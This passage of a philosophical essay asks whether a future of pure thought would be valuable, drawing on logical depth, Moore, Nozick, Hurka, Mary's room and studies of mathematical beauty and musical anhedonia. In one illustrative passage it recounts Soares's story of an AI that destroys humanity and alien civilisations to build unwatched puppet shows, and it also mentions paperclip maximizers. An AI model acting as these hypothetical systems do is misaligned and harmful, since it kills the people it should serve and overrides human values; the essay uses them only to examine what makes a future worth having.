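The physicist Charles Bennett gives a biological example in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). If every accident in the earth's history had come from a fixed formula whose results only look random, living things would be just as intricate as they are now, but their Kolmogorov complexity would be very low. So Kolmogorov complexity isn't what people admire in a forest or a theory.

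### Logical depth

Bennett wanted a measure that would be low for both a string of zeros and random noise but high for organisms, books and fossils. In *Complexity in the Universe* he recommends logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce something from a short description of it. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have led to it. The fragments of smashed glass fit together in great detail, but they are not deep, because a single hammer blow can produce them.

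A string's depth could be defined as the running time of the shortest program that prints it, but a program only a few bits longer might run far faster, so the result would depend on trivial details. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's improved definition, in which depth is the time needed to compute the string with a program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The margin s works like a significance level in statistics. If a string is deep with a margin of 20 bits, supposing it arose quickly means accepting a coincidence about as unlikely as 20 heads in a row.

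A million zeros are shallow, because the short program that prints them is also fast. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program just copies them out. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) describes the binary digits of pi as not shallow, since even a short program takes a noticeable time to work them out. But Bennett says only that a long stretch of pi might be deep, and that nobody has proved it. An ordinary laptop can calculate a million digits in about a second, so pi is not very deep in any case. The results of a long-running science would be much deeper, because they record centuries of work that has no obvious shortcut.

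Depth is much closer to what people mean when they praise complexity, but plenty of deep things are worthless. Suppose a machine scrambles a number by a fixed rule, then keeps applying the rule to the result, a trillion trillion times in all. If there is no shortcut, the final number is extremely deep, but it isn't the answer to any question, and any other number of the same length would be just as useful. Bennett describes a purer case, whose depth he can prove. A program simulates every possible computation up to a huge time limit, then prints the first string that those computations would be very unlikely to produce, so the string is special only in being hard to produce.

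Bennett also mentions a beer-can pull-tab he found on the ground outside his hotel. He calls it trivial and worthless, but thinks it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because nothing less than a civilisation could plausibly account for it. When somebody asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he replied that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". Bennett designed logical depth to explain how matter organises itself, not to say what is good, so these examples don't count against it as a measure. But anyone who equates depth with value has to accept that the pull-tab is highly valuable.

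Bennett also says that bacteria that have just died are probably still pretty deep, and become shallow only as they decay. A galaxy of thinkers who all died this morning would therefore be about as deep as it was yesterday. Copying adds very little depth. Adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile broth makes the flask much deeper, but the billions that grow from it hardly change the depth. A second civilisation identical to the first would likewise add almost no depth, however happy its members were.

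Some valuable things might even have low depth. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that a highly organised object can have low depth if its organisation lies in a long list of details that no short program could generate. A machine with thousands of unrelated, well-chosen parts might be an example, if a program could quickly assemble it from a list of its parts.

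Bennett also calls an object wise if it is deep and having it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. This comes closer to what people admire in a theory, because a great theory makes many hard questions easy. But a giant table of answers would be wise too, even if nobody understood it. The definition also includes the word "interesting", which the mathematics does not explain.

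### Variety held together by order

In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God chose the world with the simplest laws and the richest variety of events. He later equated perfection with the greatest variety combined with the greatest order. This explains why pi is more admirable than the zeros, which lack variety, or the coin tosses, which lack order. Its endlessly varied digits follow from a simple rule. Leibniz also noticed that one can draw a mathematical curve through any random scatter of ink dots, so a rule creates order only if it is fairly simple. Kolmogorov complexity made that idea exact almost three centuries later.

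Still, few people would think that carving the digits of pi on every planet in a galaxy would make the galaxy much better. Leibniz also relied on more than order and variety. He thought that minds were the most perfect beings and that their happiness was God's chief aim.

According to Moore's principle of organic unities, a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so how the parts are arranged could matter. This doesn't imply that complicated arrangements are good. Moore counted delight in cruelty among the great evils, although pleasure is one of its parts, so combining things can also produce something worse.

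Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, explains such cases differently. Moore holds that a part has the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs, whereas Dancy thinks its value can change with context, so a cruel person's pleasure might itself be bad. An admirer of joyful thought could therefore say, without relying on Moore, that joy is itself worth more when it is joy in something intricate. Both accounts can lead to the same verdict on the thinker's life, but neither explains why intricacy should add value.

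Robert Nozick tried to explain this in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that something's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which is high when very diverse material forms one tightly bound whole. Noise rates low because nothing binds it together, and so does a row of zeros, because it has no diversity. A painting unites many shapes and colours, an organism many organs, and a theory many facts. Organic unity does not require anyone to feel anything, so on this view a civilisation of unconscious theorem provers could be very valuable. *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses Nozick's idea to argue that nonhuman nature has intrinsic value, including ecosystems and species as well as individual organisms.

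Nozick's view faces a problem because so many things have organic unity. A worldwide supply chain for paperclips joins thousands of mines, ships and factories into a single process, but this unity does not seem to make the world better. Nozick could reply that it makes the world very slightly better. That is hard to disprove, but such a slight value would be a poor reason to want a galaxy full of organic unity.

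Variety might also be good without unity. Baum and Owe (2024) write in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that ethicists have studied diversity almost entirely in living things and social groups. Both are special cases, since species and people may matter for other reasons. A sceptic should therefore ask whether a desert with a thousand shapes of pebble is better than one with ten if nobody ever sees either, and it is hard to find a reason to say that it is.

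### How much one belief explains

In a series of lectures at Oxford, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2024) asks why a fundamental law of nature is well worth knowing for its own sake, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn is barely worth knowing. Many years ago, in a job interview at Harvard, he discussed whether it is good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island, and he admits that his answer could have been better.

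He now answers that the law is more general in two ways. It is about more of the world, and a person who knows it can use it to explain many other things they know. Knowledge can be general in one of these ways without the other. Biologists who study a single turtle pond north of Toronto know about a very small part of the world, but they can explain much of what happens there.

In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka offers a simple way to score explanations. Each item of knowledge is worth one point, plus one for every item below it that it helps to explain. Suppose a thinker uses one principle, Newton's theory of gravity, to explain three laws, about orbits, tides and falling bodies, and each law explains three particular facts.

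| Level | Number of items | Points for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 13 |
| Laws | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 12 |
| Facts | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Whole tree | 13 | | 34 |

Thirteen unconnected facts, such as the numbers of grains of sand on thirteen beaches, would score only 13. If the principle explained the other twelve items directly, with no laws in between, the total would be 25. Hurka does not take the exact numbers seriously, and calls this the most simple-minded way of assigning them. He would also give more credit for precise knowledge and for explaining facts of different kinds. Newton's theory was such an advance partly because it gave a single explanation for falling bodies and planets, which people had considered separate subjects.

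Hurka needs the credit for variety more than he acknowledges. Suppose thirteen truths form a single chain, in which each explains all those below it. Counting itself and the truths it explains, the top one scores 13, the next scores 12, and so on, for a total of 91. That is far more than the tree scores, although the chain may be just a long derivation on one narrow topic. Like logical depth, the simple rule rewards length for its own sake. Counting kinds of fact instead of individual facts would largely solve this problem, but it requires deciding which facts are really different, and Hurka accepts that this is partly a judgement about what is worth knowing.

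Hurka's tree is valuable because somebody knows the truths in it and understands how some explain others. Its shape isn't enough, since an army's chain of command or a set of folders on a computer can have the same shape. If the theory at the top is false but well supported by evidence, Hurka suggests giving it perhaps half the credit. It would then earn 6.5 points instead of 13, and the whole tree would earn 27.5, though its structure would be just as complex. He says explanation matters both because it exercises rational powers that other animals lack and because it makes the thinker's mind match the connections in the world. So his account supports a future full of understanding, but not one that is merely complex.

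### Puppet shows and torture

Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, tells a story about a future that is complex and worthless. An engineer who values complexity is reassured by the thought that an AI will have complicated goals. The AI then destroys humanity and every alien civilisation it can reach, and uses the matter to build galaxies of puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance and speak. No two of their utterances are alike, and small changes in the figures' surroundings alter what they say so much that the shows are complex in the technical sense. Nobody watches the shows. The AI, which never had feelings, had itself taken apart long ago.

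Several things in the story make people recoil, including that the AI has burned children to death and that Soares describes its puppets as mockeries. For a fairer test, suppose the shows began by chance on lifeless planets and harmed no one. They would then be much like Moore's beautiful world that nobody ever sees, except that they need not be beautiful. They still do not seem worth making. A follower of Nozick might find some value in them, but only in their unity, since their endless variety seems to add nothing.

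But the puppets aren't conscious, so the story shows only that complexity does not make up for the absence of minds. We can test what complexity adds when minds are present by comparing two imaginary prisons that cause the same total suffering. One inflicts a single dull, constant pain. The other inflicts an endless variety of pains, each based on a detailed theory of the prisoner's memories and fears. If complexity were good in itself, the second prison would be at least slightly better than the first. Most people would say it is no better, and many would say it is worse.

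A defender could reply that the second prison seems worse because its designers must be especially cruel. That is fair, but we can instead compare two natural diseases, one that causes a steady agony and another that causes an intricate, changing agony, with equal suffering overall. The intricate disease might be more interesting to study, but it does not seem any less bad to have. Someone might prefer it because the changes would bring relief, but then the two diseases would not involve equal suffering.

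Hurka faces the same problem with achievement, since he thinks difficult activities are good partly because of their complexity. In a footnote he considers genocide, which could be very difficult to carry out. He suggests that people who think this difficulty adds no value can make the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims.

### Would a universe without boredom be dull?

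Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the risks of AI, thinks a lack of variety could ruin a future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. The example is part of his larger argument that losing a single value could make the future worthless.

Yudkowsky doubts that every intelligent mind would get bored as people do. A gambler with a row of slot machines has to try several to learn which pays best, but every pull on a poor machine is a waste. An efficient gambler therefore explores for a while and then plays the best machine over and over. People, however, keep wanting new things for their own sake. He thinks this desire is a peculiarity of how humans evolved. He judges it moderately likely that evolved aliens would share it, and unlikely that a paperclip maximizer would.

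A paperclip maximizer could do complex work and still be dull. One reader questioned this because the maximizer would have to master molecular engineering, fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. A visiting engineer would find plenty to study, but only the visitor would be interested. Once the maximizer has found the best design for a factory, it will repeat that design across the galaxies. This criticism would not apply to a machine civilisation that went on studying physics because it cared about physics, but such a civilisation would be very different from a paperclip maximizer.

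Another reader reasonably doubted that a future of endless repetition would be so bad. A mind that cannot be bored does not suffer from having the same experience again, and a hedonist would say that a billion years of identical bliss are as good as a billion varied ones. People who disagree may just be imagining how bored they would be. But even without boredom, a mind that only repeats its experiences never learns anything, and that counts against such a life. On Hurka's account, knowing the same truth twice adds little or nothing to the value of what someone knows.

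### Discoveries and cups of tea

A civilisation of thinkers might run out of interesting things to discover, even though it seems safe from repetition because nobody needs to discover the same theorem twice. Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a future in which technology has solved every practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that people in this future could always arrange to feel blissful, so the remaining worry is whether their lives would be boring in some objective sense.

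Bostrom contrasts discoveries with cups of tea. A few decades of study might permanently exhaust what a person finds interesting in Shakespeare, and humans may be able to discover only so many profound truths. But the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one they drank a century earlier.

Greater minds could discover more truths, and mathematics will never run out of theorems, but most theorems are as dull as the product of two very long numbers. If the best ones unify many others, as Hurka thinks, thinkers may find many of them early and spend the rest of a million years on details. Bostrom suggests that even a life that had stopped developing need not be tedious, because it could resemble a living kaleidoscope, in which a few fixed rules keep producing new patterns. On a smaller scale, chess players still find new positions even though the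 rules hardly ever change.

A life's interest can't depend only on how new things are to the person living it. If it did, a baby with its first toy xylophone would have a more interesting life than almost any scientist. Bostrom makes this comparison, and hopes that more sophisticated thinking partly compensates adults. A defender of the thought-only future can say the same about a civilisation that has already made its great discoveries. Its members might learn little that was new and still understand an enormous amount.

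Thought, like the senses, can provide goods that don't run out. A mathematician can enjoy Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes for the fiftieth time. People can keep enjoying the tea because they don't need to learn anything from it, and joyful thinkers could enjoy old proofs in the same way. Unfeeling thinkers enjoy nothing, so if discovery was the only good they had, they would have nothing left once the discoveries ran out.

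### Does complexity improve what is already good?

The puppets and the diseases do not rule out the more modest view that complexity makes good things better but has no value on its own. Hurka's weaker claim about difficulty is similar. So are the hybrid theories of welfare that Hurka (2019) discusses in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*. On these theories, knowledge adds to welfare only when the knower enjoys it, but the pleasure of understanding can still rank above other pleasures.

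The best evidence for this view comes from comparing cases with equal amounts of joy. John Rawls imagined a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Many people would think a civilisation of such people worse than one whose members take exactly as much delight in working out how galaxies form. A hedonist would reply that they are again imagining their own boredom, since nobody in the grass-counting civilisation is bored. That may explain some people's preference, but it does not explain the preference of someone who keeps the equal joy firmly in mind and still thinks the astronomers have something more.

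There are at least two ways to make the view precise. Let g be the value something would have without its complexity, and let c be how complex it is.

- Multiplier: total value = g × (1 + c).
- Bonus: total value = g + c if g is greater than zero, and otherwise just g.

Under both rules, the puppet shows have no value because g is zero. The rules differ on the intricate disease. If its pain has a value of −10 and c is 2, the multiplier makes it −30, three times as bad as a simple disease with the same pain, while the bonus rule leaves it at −10. The multiplier seems too harsh here, but the bonus rule has a stranger result. If the galaxy of puppet shows also contained one mildly contented mouse, g would be barely above zero, yet the bonus rule would add the full value of the galaxy's complexity.

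The mouse causes trouble because its contentment has nothing to do with the shows. A better rule would count only the complexity of what somebody enjoys or understands. Veit required the same kind of link between pleasure and desire. Under this rule, the mouse adds a little value of its own and the puppets add none. The astronomers do get credit for complexity, because they delight in the intricate workings of galaxies. This credit should also have a limit. Hurka says that making knowledge more general must add less and less value, and that the total must have an upper bound, since otherwise knowing a single law would be worth vastly more than is believable.

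Even with these repairs, greater complexity does not always make a good thing better. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Their proof was far more complicated than Euclid's proof about primes, and many mathematicians were disappointed, because they learned from it that the theorem was true without getting much sense of why. They would have preferred a simpler proof, closer to Leibniz's ideal of a great variety of things that follow from something simple enough to grasp.

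People who say they value complex thought may therefore really value understanding, which is often complex only because the world is. In that case, complexity can't make unfeeling thought valuable if knowledge without feeling is worthless, though it can make joyful thought better than simple contentment. But complexity doesn't give thought an advantage over art. A fugue also draws great variety from a short theme, and a listener who follows it can delight in its order as much as a mathematician delights in a proof.

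## What would be lost without art, music and the pleasures of the senses?

If a fugue and a proof delight people in much the same way, joyful thinkers without music would still have part of what it offers. How much they would lose depends on what else art and the senses contribute, which might include pleasure that thought cannot replace, knowledge that people can get only from experience, or works and skills that are valuable in themselves.

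### Pleasure on a bad day

If the thinkers got as much pleasure from number theory as people get from food, music, sex and sunshine combined, a hedonist would have to say they were missing nothing.

People who gave up art, music and the pleasures of the senses for complex thought might well get less pleasure overall. The pleasure of research depends on making progress, but a warm bath is pleasant even on a day when a proof fails. Stapledon's Great Brains had nothing else to enjoy when their research stalled, and they became jealous and cruel. Pleasures of the senses also require no talent, so someone who will never understand a theorem can enjoy a peach as much as a genius can.

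But anyone who can design a mind that loves topology can presumably also design one that stays cheerful when its work goes badly. These considerations show that the thinkers need an easy, reliable source of pleasure, which could be something other than art or the senses.

People may also want more from art than pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be much more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them. Many music lovers would feel the same about a pill that gave them the joy of a symphony without their hearing the music.

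### What Mary learns

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she learns every physical fact about colour, light and the brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. He argued from this that the physical facts are not all the facts, a conclusion he later gave up. But even someone who thinks everything is physical can agree that Mary gains something from seeing red.

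Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains when she first sees red. Jackson originally thought she learns a new fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought she gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red and to recognise it. Others say she becomes acquainted with red, much as someone who has read every guidebook to Venice becomes acquainted with the city by going there. On any of these views, a pure thinker would lack what Mary gains. If Jackson's original view is right, a civilisation devoted to knowledge has a special reason to mind, because no amount of further thought could fill the gap in its science.

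It is less clear how much this gap matters. On Hurka's account, the knowledge most worth having explains many other things, and knowing what red looks like explains very little. Acquaintance can also be unwelcome, as it would be if Mary learned what toothache is like. Seeing red seems very valuable to her mainly because she can now enjoy paintings, gardens and sunsets. If so, acquaintance is valuable chiefly when the thing experienced is good.

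No civilisation could have every kind of experience, just as humans cannot experience echolocation as a bat does. Mary's story therefore supports giving the thinkers some sensory experience, but it gives little reason to choose colour and sound over senses that no human has had.

### Works, skills and shared feelings

The value of skill is no special reason to keep art. Audiences admire a concert pianist's skill as well as the sound, and a pianist may practise for twenty years to acquire it, but thinkers master difficult skills too.

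The works themselves are a more promising reason to keep art, although few people think a work has much value when nobody experiences it. Yudkowsky concludes that he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room. He thinks that in both art and science, full value requires a real object and somebody's experience of it. So the question is what people get from experiencing a work of art that they could not get from a proof.

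In *What Is Art?*, Leo Tolstoy argued that an artist passes on a feeling so that the audience comes to share it. Proofs do this poorly, since one that took its author three miserable years can read just like one that took an afternoon. The thinkers could describe their misery in plain prose, but a description of grief usually conveys much less than a song does. Unfeeling thinkers would have no feelings to share, but if Tolstoy is right, joyful thinkers would have few good ways of sharing theirs, which may be the most serious loss in their world.

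In *Art* (1914), the critic Clive Bell proposed that visual art moves people through "significant form", an arrangement of lines and colours that matters more than anything it depicts. He saw a close relation between appreciating art and appreciating mathematical solutions. If Bell is right that form matters most, proofs could replace much of what art provides.

### Could an ideal world be purely mental?

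Moore gave one of the best-known arguments that the ideal world must include more than thought. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods anyone can imagine. He doubts that anyone who has considered the question has ever disagreed.

He divides the enjoyment of beauty into parts. To appreciate Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, for example, a listener must notice how the notes form melodies and harmonies, and must also feel an emotion that suits them. Either the awareness or the emotion alone would have little or no value, but together they form an organic unity of great value.

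Moore adds that admiration is better still if the thing admired is real and the admirer believes it is. He imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable companions, none of which exist. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the companions were real.

Knowledge therefore makes the greatest goods better, but Moore thinks it has little or no value by itself. He ranks affection above the enjoyment of beauty, and he thinks the best thing of all is "the love of love", which means appreciating other people's affection for one another. On this ranking, even well-informed thought is worth almost nothing without feeling.

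Joyful thought does much better, perhaps better than Moore expected. He defines a thing as beautiful if contemplating it with admiration is good in itself, and an elegant proof could meet that definition. A mathematician who understands the proof, delights in it and correctly believes that it works has everything Moore requires for the enjoyment of beauty. If the thinkers also love one another, they might have some of what he values most.

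Moore doubted that affection could be as valuable without bodies. People show their character through looks, words and actions, and he found it very difficult to imagine appreciating a mind without any bodily expression. So far as he could, such appreciation seemed to him to be worth less. His impression is weak evidence about other kinds of mind, because he was human and humans start reading faces in infancy.

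He then turns to philosophers who believed that a perfect world would be purely spiritual. His argument against them is roughly as follows.

1. Enjoying beauty in art and nature is a great good.
2. In the clearest cases, this enjoyment includes an awareness of material qualities, such as colours.
3. Without these qualities, what remains is something else, which we do not know to be as valuable.
4. So a world without them would lack many of the greatest goods we know.
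5. Adding them to any purely mental good would make the total better, unless the addition spoiled the whole, and nobody has shown that it would.

The argument does not require a material world, because Moore allows that the colours could be imaginary as long as somebody is aware of them. A mind running on a computer could therefore have this good if it experienced colour.

An admirer of pure thought could resist the fifth step by pointing out that time and energy are limited. Time spent on music can't be spent on mathematics, so a civilisation that adds concerts may have to give up some theorems. Moore would gladly accept that trade, because he thinks knowledge has so little value by itself. Someone who values understanding as highly as beauty would probably still give up a little of it for music, since a million years of research would include many hours that could go to concerts with almost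 no loss of understanding.

Moore's conclusion is about the best possible world. Like the preference of Plato's Protarchus for a mixed life, it does not settle whether a world short of the best would be poor or merely imperfect. Moore also concedes that something completely unknown to us might be better than any world containing the goods we know, though he sees no reason to believe it.

### Would thinkers invent their own art?

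If people enjoy proofs in much the way they enjoy paintings, a civilisation of joyful thinkers would already have something like art. In *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014) looked for a brain response common to both pleasures. They asked 16 mathematicians at postgraduate or postdoctoral level to rate 60 formulae from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful). About two weeks later, the mathematicians rated the same formulae as ugly, neutral or beautiful inside a brain scanner, then reported how well they had understood each one. The researchers excluded one participant from the analysis.

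The mathematicians most consistently admired Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, which links five fundamental constants in one short line, and most consistently disliked Srinivasa Ramanujan's infinite series for 1/π, which is full of large, apparently arbitrary numbers. All 14 who answered questions about their feelings said that a beautiful equation gave them pleasure, happiness or satisfaction. One compared the response to hearing beautiful music.

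Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was higher when the mathematicians found a formula more beautiful, even after the researchers allowed for how well each person understood it. Ishizu and Zeki (2011), in *Toward A Brain-Based Theory of Beauty*, had found that activity in much the same place rose when 21 people saw paintings or heard music they considered beautiful.

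The result is suggestive but only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.047 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The region also responds to other rewards, including drinks that people prefer, so the common activity may reflect liking in general. Zeki and colleagues point out that equations, paintings and music each also engage different areas. Because all the mathematicians could see and had grown up around music, the experiment cannot show that a mind without senses would find an equation beautiful.

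*Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, by Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), tested whether people who are not mathematicians also respond aesthetically to mathematics. About 300 Americans recruited online read four short mathematical arguments, including one that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. They rated from 0 to 10 how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. A second group of about the same size read the arguments and rated their similarity to 20-second clips of piano music instead.

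People agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict. The typical correlation between one person's rankings and everyone else's was 0.22 for paintings and 0.09 for music. For the number trick, 33% ranked a Bach fugue as the most similar of the four clips, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Such matches may have nothing to do with beauty. In a pilot study, some people matched a painting of a group of bears with an argument that mentioned a group of friends. Johnson and Steinerberger replaced that painting and ran a third study, in which another 300 people rated the arguments and the paintings separately on ten qualities. Elegance, profundity and clarity best predicted beauty for both. But people without training in higher mathematics relied almost entirely on elegance when they judged the arguments. In the first study, the rankings of eight professional mathematicians,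 a small sample, also did not clearly agree with the public's.

The beauty ratings in the third study may be more informative. The paintings averaged between 7.3 and 8.5 out of 10, and the arguments between 2.6 and 4.3. So for most people a proof is a poor substitute for a picture, though that may be because they lack training. *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, which follows up the scanning experiment, argues that only people versed in mathematics can experience the beauty of its formulae. Everyone in a civilisation of thinkers would have that training.

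These thinkers would also have a reason to make things just because they were beautiful. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov published a book of 53 poems and 18 chess problems, and said that composing both required the same virtues, including originality and harmony. If joyful thinkers composed puzzles and proofs to delight one another, it would be hard to deny that they had art. A future strictly without art would then have to exclude composing for delight too, perhaps because its inhabitants cared only whether a result was true. A more natural version would exclude only art for the senses, and would lose less.

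### A sense made for programming

Abstract thought might also acquire its own sensual side. In *Sensual Experience*, Yudkowsky compares writing a computer program with riding a motorcycle. He has felt exhilarated when a program finally worked on the dozenth try, and he doubts that a typical moment on a motorcycle feels any better. But when he programs, he says, "there's no wind on my face".

Yudkowsky attributes the difference to how the brain evolved. Running from a tiger fills the field of vision with motion and engages the senses of balance, touch and limb position. Large areas of the brain specialise in this work because human ancestors did it constantly. Those ancestors never wrote programs, so people have to read code as letters on a screen and understand it with more general abilities. He suggests that a being intelligent enough to alter brains safely could give people new senses for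 code and new brain areas to handle them.

He also describes a paralysed patient who learned to move a computer cursor with signals from his brain. When asked what it felt like, the patient said it didn't feel like anything. A direct link between a mind and its work may therefore not be enough for sensual experience. The engineers would also have to work out how to make the link feel like something.

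If they succeeded, an astronomer might feel the pull of a cluster of galaxies as people feel a strong current in a river. Such a future would include sensual experience, so it would no longer be one of thought alone. Yudkowsky wants these senses because he thinks abstract work lacks something without them, which partly supports the critics. But his proposal also shows that the thinkers could gain what they lack without learning to enjoy peaches or violins.

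### People without music or smell

Some healthy people already live with little or no pleasure from music. Those studied in *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues, 2014) perceived music normally and were not depressed, but they rated pleasant music as less enjoyable than other people did and showed no bodily reaction to it. They responded normally to winning money.

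*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, a person known as BW. On a questionnaire about the rewards of music, people in the comparison group scored 50 on average and BW scored −9. BW also answered questions about physical pleasures. For questions about sounds, 90.9% of BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure, compared with 19.6% for the comparison group. For all other questions the figures were 21.7% and 16.8%, so BW's enjoyment of other physical pleasures was close to normal.

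Researchers have traced the difference partly to the brain. Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, scanned three groups of 15 people who differed in how much they enjoyed music. Those who did not enjoy it had a weaker response in the system that connects hearing with reward. Their other pleasures do not depend on that connection, which helps explain how someone can get no pleasure from music but still enjoy other things. People with musical anhedonia may not lose music entirely, since *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* reports that they still feel like moving to a rhythm.

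These studies measured pleasure and reward, but research on smell comes closer to measuring how well people's lives are going. Ilona Croy and colleagues (2012) compared 32 people born without a sense of smell with 36 others of similar age. The two groups differed only slightly in most of the daily activities that involve smell, but those who could not smell felt less secure socially and had a higher risk of depressive symptoms and household accidents. In a 2014 review of research on smell disorders, Croy, Steven Nordin and Thomas Hummel found that people who lose their sense of smell often enjoy food less and worry about failing to smell smoke or spoiled food. Most cope well, but a minority become depressed or report a noticeably worse quality of life.

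Bodiless thinkers would not face some of these harms, such as kitchen fires. People who lose their sense of smell know what they are missing, while those born without it are mostly untroubled by its absence. This difference fits the distinction Aquinas's account suggests between a soul that has lost its body and an angel that never had one.

BW still enjoys food and company, and people who cannot smell can listen to music. Human lives seem to survive the loss of one source of pleasure because so many others remain, but a future of thought alone would remove nearly all of them at once. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that nobody needs any of these goods. People with musical anhedonia also live among composers and singers, so we can't judge from their lives how good a world would be if nobody had ever sung.

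### Could one loss empty the future?

How much a civilisation would lose depends on how different goods combine. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make a future worthless. Besides the mind that forever replays a single experience, he imagines one that constantly feels it has made a discovery, found a perfect lover or helped a friend, without ever doing any of these things. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

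Yudkowsky adds that not every loss would strip the future of all value, and art is not among his examples of losses that would. He would prefer a civilisation of conscious beings with enjoyable experiences that do not endlessly repeat, who learn, discover and choose freely, and who care about more than their own pleasant feelings. Joyful thinkers could meet all these conditions. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky lists art among the things he values for their own sake, so he would presumably regard its absence as a loss. But his argument that value is fragile gives no particular reason to think this loss would leave the future with nothing of value.

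We can illustrate the loss by scoring a future from 0 to 1 on thought (T), feeling (F), and art and sensation (A), with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. There are two simple ways to combine the scores.

- Weighted sum: value = 0.4T + 0.3F + 0.3A.
- Weighted product: value = T^0.4 × F^0.3 × A^0.3.

| Future | T | F | A | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
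| Joyful thought | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Joyful thought with a tenth of the art and sensation | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The full mixture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights are invented, but the pattern would be similar with others. Under the sum, each good adds the same amount whatever else is present, so thought is worth 0.4 even if the thinkers feel nothing. Sidgwick and Moore would both deny this. Under the product, a score of zero for any good makes the whole future worthless. A galaxy of astronomers who delight in their work but have no art or sensation is then worth no more than an empty one. Giving them a tenth of the usual art and sensation would make their future half as good as the full mixture. Even a thousandth would raise its value from 0 to about 0.13, and it is hard to believe that so small an addition could make so much difference.

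The product also depends heavily on how we group the goods. If music had a score of its own, BW's life would be worth nothing, which is absurd, so a defender of the product has to group music with other goods that can replace it. But the beauty of proofs might belong in that group too. Joyful thinkers score zero only if the beauty of proofs cannot even partly replace the beauty of music and painting.

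A mixed rule gives more believable results. Let feeling multiply everything else, while thought and art add to each other:

value = F × (0.6T + 0.4A)

Thought without feeling is then worth 0, joyful thought 0.6 and the full mixture 1. This is close to Moore's idea that awareness is worth little without emotion, and to Yudkowsky's that a discovery needs someone to take joy in it. Someone who thinks unfeeling thought is valuable could replace feeling with consciousness in the formula. Either way, losing art makes the future worse but not worthless.

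The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt about whether value is fragile. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine. *Value is Fragile* implies that their values would ruin the future. He argues that if small differences in values can ruin the future, many people would ruin it by one another's standards. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific changes, so they do not show that every small change is disastrous.

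According to Carlsmith, the nearest thing to a formal argument for fragility concerns extreme optimisation. Two goals may lead to the same actions in ordinary life but diverge when somebody with enormous power pursues one of them to the limit. This matters here because a thought-only future could lose art in different ways. Thinkers with no interest in music could still value friendship, rest and one another's happiness. A machine that maximised the quantity of thought would have no reason to preserve any of these if they slowed the thinking down. Such a machine might ruin the future, but it would do so by eliminating much more than music.

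In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the related view that a civilisation could avoid catastrophe and become rich and free, yet easily miss most of the value it could have had. A single serious mistake may be enough, and there are many possible mistakes, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly. They suggest that the value of the future may behave like a product of many factors. If there were six equally important factors and a civilisation scored 0.9 on each, it would get only about 0.53 of the best achievable value. If it scored 0.1 on one factor and 1 on the rest, it would get 0.1.

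A lack of art and sensation might be one of these mistakes, although we can't tell from the general argument whether they deserve a factor of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure a future against the best that a civilisation could achieve, and even a very good future can score low on that scale. If the best achievable future were a million times better than the present world, a future with a tenth of that value would still be a hundred thousand times better than the present. A galaxy of joyful mathematicians could therefore fall far short of the best possible future and still be well worth having.

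## Is valuing complex thought only the taste of people who like thinking?

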